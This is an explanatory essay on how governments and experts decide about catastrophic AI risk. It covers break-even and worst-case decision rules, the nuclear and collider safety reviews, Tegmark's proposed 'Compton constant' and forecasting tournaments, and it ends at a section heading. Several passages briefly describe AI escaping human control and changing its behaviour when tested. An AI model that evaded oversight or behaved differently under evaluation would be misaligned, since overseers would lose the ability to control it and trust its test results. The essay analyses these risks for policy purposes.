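# How collective decisions about catastrophic AI risk go wrong

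## Choosing a policy when the probability of disaster is unknown

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. Definitions of that harm range from an event that kills 50 people to human extinction, so an estimate of the risk means little without a definition of the harm it covers. The most severe harm is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity does not recover. No such event has happened, and nobody can measure how likely one is, but governments, companies and groups of experts still have to decide what to do about it. One developer's error could harm people everywhere, so the consequences are collective even when a single party makes the choice.

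Much of the concern is about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using AI to do deliberate harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) limits its survey of methods to these dangers. The second international AI safety report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, found the technology's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain" (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

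### What makes the uncertainty deep

Most risk estimates rely on counting past cases. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. When a disaster has not yet happened, engineers can sometimes estimate its probability from the smaller failures that would cause it. For the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts broke a severe nuclear accident down into such failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them into a figure for the whole. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this method will work for AI without much adaptation, because engineers must be able to list in advance the ways a system may fail. AI developers also have no blueprint to reason from. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers fit billions of numbers to data and then observe how the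 resulting model behaves, rather than assembling it from parts they understand.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which has a measurable probability, from uncertainty, which does not. John Maynard Keynes gave examples of uncertainty, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, and concluded, "We simply do not know." *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023), gives another example, the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. Policy analysts now use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for cases where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with AI, analysts cannot even list all the disasters to which they would like to attach probabilities.

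An example in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) helps to separate ignorance from randomness. A player has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. These faces suggest that the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on how many of the hidden faces have stars. A few hundred rolls would settle the question for the die, but nobody can repeat the development of AI hundreds of times to learn the probability of disaster.

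Humanity cannot learn to prevent its own extinction by trial and error. A town that builds its flood wall too low can raise it after a flood, but an extinct species cannot correct its mistake. Agreement is also harder because a company earns money as soon as it releases a powerful model, while any disaster would come later and fall mostly on people who gained little from the release. Restrictions also impose losses on some people, who can ask for a justification. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which would require a government to persuade the companies and people who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

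Decision-makers can act against a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to act against one that does (a missed warning). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both errors for a proposed treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humanity dies out. If they wrongly halt, they forgo economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty or break it. Regulators have made both mistakes before. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) pointed to case studies of governments that responded too slowly to asbestos and sulphur dioxide. Twenty years later, he remarked that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which other scholars had offered as model cases for precaution, had come to look badly out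 of date as examples.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can require safeguards for advanced AI at a cost of 45 units. If AI turns out to be dangerous, society loses 1,000 units without the safeguards and 100 with them. If AI is benign, society loses only what it spent on any safeguards. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Total cost | AI proves dangerous | AI proves benign |
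|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 145 | 45 |
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |

The standard method is to compare expected losses. An analyst multiplies the loss in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous. With safeguards the expected loss is 45 + 100p, and without them it is 1,000p. The two are equal when 45 = 900p, which gives p = 0.05, so the government should buy the safeguards only if p is above 5%.

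To use this break-even figure, the government only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below 5%. If everyone agrees that p is somewhere between 10% and 60%, the safeguards are worth adopting whatever the exact value. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis to regulators who know the upper and lower limits of a cost or benefit but not the odds in between. For AI, the limits are too far apart for this method to help. In a study that Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 45.1 units with safeguards and 1 without; at 25%, it is 70 with them and 250 without. The two groups would therefore give the government opposite advice, even with correct arithmetic.

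Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe should not guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of similar events and no theory of that quality, and their success on other questions does not make up for the lack. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show, under a common scoring rule, that a perfect forecaster was doing better.

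In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies that the estimates do have a basis, because each step towards disaster has precedents. Machines already outperform people in narrow fields, AI systems already behave in ways their makers did not intend, and humans have driven less capable species to extinction. An expert can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three together. The precedents are enough to show that the danger is plausible, but they leave each estimate very uncertain. If a reasonable person could put each step anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, and the 5% that matters to the government lies well inside that range.

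A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert who gave it knows. Lohn shows that an estimate of 25% can come from an expert who has all the relevant information and puts a quarter of the weight on catastrophe, or from one who assigns 0.001 to the evidence for catastrophe, 0.003 to the evidence against it and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. The government learns much only from the first expert. Lohn proposes asking experts two separate questions, how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, but concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

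The decision also depends on the assumed size of the loss. If an unguarded disaster would cause a loss of 100,000 units and the safeguards would still prevent nine tenths of it, the break-even probability drops from 5% to 0.05%. Some people regard extinction as an almost limitless loss because it would rule out every future life. On that view, nearly any probability above zero justifies nearly any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the stakes are infinite.

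### Rules that need no probability

A decision-maker who doesn't know the probability of disaster can compare worst cases. The worst result is a loss of 145 units with safeguards and 1,000 without them, so a cautious government buys safeguards. Economists call this rule maximin. Another rule minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the loss under the chosen policy and the loss under the best policy for that outcome. If AI is benign, a government that bought safeguards has a regret of 45 units, the loss from a false alarm. If AI is dangerous, a government that bought none has a regret of 855 units (1,000 minus 145), the loss from a missed warning. This rule therefore also favors buying safeguards.

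The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein retells, defends the worst-case rule with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, choosing the first gamble would seem foolhardy. Following John Rawls, Gardiner argues that such caution makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains it gives up, and the riskier option may end in a result that one can hardly accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Tokson applies worst-case reasoning to AI and concludes that regulators should act before anyone can quantify the danger.

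The condition about gains matters a great deal. The safeguards in the example are cheap, but a government that looked only at worst cases would still buy them for 899 units, since 899 + 100 is less than 1,000, even if the danger had one chance in a million. Minimising the largest regret is less extreme and favours the safeguards up to a price of 450 units, which is also the price at which the two policies have equal expected losses when p is 50%. In a choice between two policies with two possible outcomes, minimising the largest regret amounts to treating danger and safety as equally likely. Sunstein considers that assumption arbitrary when nobody has a reason to believe it.

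Societies also face more than one danger. Sunstein imagines a society with 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities nobody knows, alongside as many lesser hazards with known odds. If it uses its resources to remove even one of the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left to prevent a serious harm that has a 90% chance of happening. Eliminating every worst case from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Sunstein does not reject the worst-case rule on these grounds. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the losses from caution are bearable, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

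### When the safeguards have a worst case of their own

The precautionary principle is the closest environmental law comes to worst-case reasoning, and its versions differ greatly in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on the seas went further, saying that even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

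In 2003, Sunstein accepted the weak version as a truism that is useful against people who demand certainty before they will act. He argued that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option, including strict regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle against creating risks rules out all of them. The strong version seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the consequences. They feel losses from the status quo more keenly than forgone gains, think of vivid hazards first, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

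The worked example shows how this happens if we add one possibility, in which AI is benign but safeguards slow careful developers so much that a hostile state takes the lead, at a loss of 1,200 units. The worst case is now 1,245 units with safeguards and 1,000 without them, so a government that adopted safeguards out of caution must now reject them for the same reason.Minimizing the largest regret also favors rejecting them, since that regret is 1,245 with safeguards and 855 without. Someone else can then describe a still worse disaster under free development, and the recommendation reverses again. Whoever describes the worst scenario therefore decides the policy, even though no new evidence has come in at any stage.

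Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature. On Sachs's reading, the strong principle obliges firms to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, but does not require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. This is a good reply to the charge of paralysis, because a rule about who must produce evidence can operate whatever the evidence shows. It leaves open how much evidence is enough, and for a technology whose failures nobody can list in advance, a regulator could set a standard that no product would ever meet.

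### Policies that do tolerably well in many futures

In robust decision-making, analysts take a candidate policy and search for the futures in which it fails, rather than first agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the best policy under it. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper began to develop the method at the research organisation RAND in the early 1990s, while working on climate change and on eastern European countries' transition from communism to market economies. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how computers test each strategy against a great many plausible futures, after which analysts pick out the scenarios that matter for the choice. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whichever future occurs. It is often adaptive, beginning with modest steps and changing as information comes in.

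In the example, an adaptive policy might spend 10 units now on testing and monitoring, and 45 more on the full safeguards only if a warning appears.

| Total cost in each future | Full safeguards | Staged safeguards | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is benign | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| AI is dangerous and gives early warning | 145 | 155 | 1,000 |
| AI is dangerous and gives no warning | 145 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
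| AI is benign, but full safeguards let a hostile state take the lead | 1,245 | 10 | 0 |

A result is tolerable here if it lies within 50 units of the best that any policy achieves in that future. By this standard, full safeguards are tolerable except where the hostile state takes the lead, and staged safeguards are tolerable except where disaster comes without warning. Having no safeguards is intolerable whenever AI is dangerous, yet a strict worst-case rule would select it from this table, because its worst-case figure of 1,000 is lower than the other policies' 1,010 and 1,245. The table does not settle the choice between full and staged safeguards, but it shows that the parties disagree about whether a disaster without warning is more credible than a rival's victory, and they can look for evidence on that.

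Choosing a policy without probabilities still requires judgement. Someone has to choose which futures to consider. In the discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an advocate of the method granted that this choice can be arbitrary but said that selection methods and judgement calls reduce the problem. Carpenter and colleagues propose that a team routinely write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurers estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Someone must also decide what counts as tolerable. Lowering the margin from 50 units to 20 makes full safeguards fail in the ordinary benign future as well.

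*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are useful across scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, but warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. The question is fair, because a measure that is useful only for preventing a catastrophe will always look like waste if none was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor's test therefore excludes most of the expensive measures in dispute before anyone has weighed them.

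### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good, because people who judge the decision afterwards know how things turned out and the decision-maker did not. In the simple version of the example, suppose the best available evidence put p at 1%. The expected loss is 10 units without safeguards and 46 with them, so a government that went without them decided well, even though it has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units. If the evidence put p at 20%, the expected loss would be 200 units without safeguards and 65 with them. The government should then buy the safeguards, even though there is an 80% chance that AI will prove benign and critics will call the 45 units wasted.

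A group's decision is better judged by what it knew and could have found out at the time than by the outcome. At the break-even probability of 5%, either policy has an expected loss of 50 units. If a perfect test could reveal whether AI was dangerous, the government would buy safeguards only when it needed them. It would then lose 145 units if AI was dangerous and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 7.25 units. The test would therefore be worth up to 42.75 units, almost the price of the safeguards. Real tests are imperfect and take time. In guidance that applied until 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget advised agencies to consider deferring a decision until they had better data, but reminded them that delay also has costs. A group that could easily have learned the answer but did not look decided badly, even if nothing went wrong, while one that had no means of knowing deserves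 some leniency, whether it missed a warning or raised a false alarm.

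## Physicists judge whether an experiment could end the world

At least three times, physicists have had to decide whether to run an experiment that might conceivably destroy the Earth. They were better placed than most groups that face an unprecedented danger, because they could check the fear against well-tested laws and events in space. All three experiments went ahead and the Earth survived, but it probably would have survived even if the physicists had been reckless.

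### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, when a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which might then heat the air around it and spread across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, worked through the problem. He recalled in an interview with Horgan that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

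Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, so they compared the two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a smaller margin as the air grew hotter. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The case for safety had been entirely theoretical at the time of the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion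 rates in the 1950s and found them lower than those assumed in LA-602.

The best-known part of the story is a probability of disaster, although LA-602 doesn't contain one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton, which Yiu (2020) quotes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore Compton's limit, and the supposed estimate was slightly lower. Later writers have misreported these odds. Horgan gives them as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

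Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, who had never seen the calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is uncertain how much of the interview took place. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a figure. Bethe suggested to him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that he did think about three in a million was the highest risk that the wartime bomb could justify, which would mean that one physicist had settled on a limit for everyone alive.

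Bethe's own wording also changed. Soon after the war, Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but in the 1970s he wrote that it was "simply impossible". The difference matters a great deal when the whole world is at stake, and physicists had to confront it again half a century later.

### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, before the collider started up, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* to a reader who feared it would create black holes. He dismissed that danger but mentioned another, which he called "not plausible", and the press began to cover it. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters. They finished by the end of September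 and saw no reason to delay the collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European laboratory building a competing machine.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary nuclei into more of itself. A strangelet would be dangerous only if such matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make one, and the lump had a negative charge, so that it attracted nuclei instead of repelling them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

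They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with stars, planets and moons for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could destroy the universe, natural ones should have done so already. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has caused a disaster. The chance of disaster per collision is therefore unlikely to be much more than one in 10⁴⁷. RHIC's operators planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, and multiplying that number by the chance per collision gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum.

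The argument is weaker for strangelets. When a cosmic ray strikes the Moon, the debris moves fast, and a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A second group, with links to CERN, therefore studied collisions between cosmic rays in open space, which can also leave slow debris. Newly forming stars would sweep up any strangelets, and the strangelets would then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and from this the group derived an upper bound of one in 50 million on the probability of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life. The bound does not cover the possibility that a strangelet would decay before it reached a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth.

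CERN asked five physicists, four of them on its own staff, to review the safety of the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions had already equaled about 100,000 complete LHC programs on the Earth and 10³¹ across the visible universe. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

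### What risk would be acceptable, and to whom

Kent objected that nobody had asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. A one in 50 million chance of killing the six billion people then alive amounts to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious bound for strangelets, one in 100,000, amounts to 60,000. Both probabilities are upper bounds rather than estimates, and Kent accepted that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. He argued that anyone who offers an upper bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to run a risk that high.

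In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers described an even weaker bound, one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized them, they removed such remarks, and in the revised version they explicitly declined to say what level of risk is acceptable. They rested their case on theory, with the cosmic-ray bounds as support. Kent thought this position might be defensible, but it was not the one that had reassured the public. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorization based on the revised text, and in 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

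Kent used British rules on nuclear waste to find a limit consistent with existing policy. Those rules in effect forbid a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The same standard applied to six billion people gives a limit of roughly one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter.

Kent discussed several objections to so strict a standard. It leaves out the benefits of research, it might halt many other human activities, and people already live with natural risks such as a large asteroid impact, whose yearly probability is about one in 100 million. He answered the point about benefits well, by noting that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.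 But Kent used the resulting figure of 120 deaths only to test whether the bound was reassuring by itself. The complaint would be fair if he had presented the figure as a forecast.

Kent's complaint about who decides is harder to answer. The laboratories chose the reviewers, who applied their own standards of acceptable risk to people who had no say. He wanted society to agree on limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also calls for someone to play devil's advocate, because even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake.

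### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry about error into a formula. An expert who reports that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really given the chance that it happens if the expert's argument is sound. But the argument may rest on a wrong theory, a model that omits something important or a slip in the arithmetic. This possibility is called model uncertainty. Since the argument must be either sound or flawed, the full probability is the sum of two terms:

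P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If that replaced the expert's figure, with the same assumptions about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

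A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received close scrutiny, though they say physics may be less prone to error. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that a test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

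The collider reviews had flaws too. Advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only look back from a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival doesn't show whether such disasters are common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years.

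Model uncertainty raises an estimate of one in a billion, because doubt about the argument can hardly lower a number that small. It could in principle lower other estimates, and would lower one close to 100%.

The physicists' better reply is that a mistake in a safety report doesn't create a way for the world to end. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the assumptions that invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the chance of disaster were only one in a billion even when the argument was flawed, the second term would shrink to one in a trillion and the expert's original figure would stand. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what probability to assign to disaster if the argument is flawed. They calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, that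 probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought a figure that low needed its own argument.

Reviewers can also reduce the chance that the whole case fails by adding a second argument that does not depend on the first. The table uses two assumed probabilities: a one-in-a-thousand chance that any given argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if every argument fails.

| Safety case | Chance that every argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
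|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| Two arguments, where the second fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

The second argument makes the case 500 times safer if the two are independent, but only ten times safer if they share some weaknesses. Correlated errors are mistakes that several arguments or experts share.

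The LHC's safety case on black holes has three layers. Theory predicts that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once, though nobody has observed this. If the theory is wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, because the process that would neutralize them relies on similar physics. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible harm so far. If black holes are both stable and neutral, some would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth for billions of years, while faster-growing ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this design because each layer covers a failure in the one before. But as Kent warned about RHIC, cosmic-ray bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions, so one wrong theory could weaken several layers at once.

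### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Tegmark, the physicist who had helped to correct the collider argument, asked AI companies to do a similar calculation before releasing an all-powerful AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes a paper in which he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology define the "Compton constant" as the probability that such an AI escapes human control. Tegmark wanted companies to calculate this number rigorously and told the newspaper that it was not enough to say "we feel good about it". His own figure was 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hoped that results from several companies would create political pressure for common safety rules.

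The Los Alamos physicists' work is a weaker precedent for judging AI risk than it may seem. They showed that a nuclear reaction in the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and there is no good evidence that they calculated a probability of catastrophe. They could compare the energy gained and lost because they understood the forces between nuclei. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable system will do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that safety arguments can rest on direct measurement when uncertainty is low, but must rely on structural and theoretical arguments when it is extreme. A safety argument for superintelligent AI would therefore have to rely on theory, which is its weakest part.

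AI developers also have no equivalent of cosmic rays, because superintelligent machines don't occur in nature. Companies can test their existing models, but the next one may differ in a way that matters for safety. It may also change its behavior in response to the test, which a nitrogen nucleus cannot do. Tegmark stressed this difference in July 2026, when he told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have "goals on their own" and can pursue them in the world.

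Suppose a company calculates a Compton constant of one in a million. Because there is so little theory to support it, the argument might have an even chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of losing control might be one in ten. With these invented numbers, the total risk is about 5%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same assumptions would lower Tegmark's 90% to 50%. Agreement among several companies would add little confidence, since they build their systems in similar ways and could easily make the same mistake.

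The collider cases are more useful as a guide to procedure. Someone would still have to decide how large a Compton constant is tolerable. Kent's advice to settle that beforehand, with people who have no stake in the project, applies just as well to an AI company. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family can refuse, but most people cannot veto an AI company's decision to release a model.

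*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers, arguing that decision-makers often have nothing better than experts' judgment and that doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The collider reviewers could say that established physics ruled out a catastrophe, and their critics had to look for hidden flaws in that argument. With AI, some of the warnings come from people building it. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a chance that AI would kill all of humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

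## Forecasters and AI experts fail to agree on the chance of catastrophe

If a government can't get the probability of an AI disaster from theory or observation, it can still ask for the judgment of AI specialists or people who have forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought such groups together and encouraged them to change each other's minds. Both times, the groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start, so a government that wants one number has to combine their answers itself.

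### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered disease. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

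Such rewards are hard to design, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that slow feedback makes forecasting tournaments poorly suited to the subject. The organizers therefore also offered bonuses to participants who accurately predicted the others' answers, to test whether this skill is an early sign of good long-range judgment.

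In the tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. The table gives each group's median forecast. The figures for AI come from AI experts, and the others from experts on all the threats.

| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

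Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the two sides disagreed most about AI, and that people who gave a high probability for one threat tended to give high probabilities for the others. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about how fragile humanity is rather than about AI.

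The forecasts may also reflect who took part more than what experts in general believe. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement many of whose members see AI as a leading danger to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also blamed the format. They debated in written comments, sometimes waited more than a week for a reply, and may have grown stubborn out of loyalty to their teams. The groups' track records don't settle which one to trust, because both did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

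### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organizers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested some of this second group.

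The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks, and each had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

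| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Lohn's example of two groups at 0.1% and 25% comes from the start of this project. The groups' forecasts then converged slightly, but little of that was due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered theirs.

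Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could learn from the results of joint studies, whereas the AI groups had only arguments about the future.

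### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues examined whether the disagreement came from misunderstanding, different expectations for the near future, different expectations for the distant future, or beliefs that go beyond AI.

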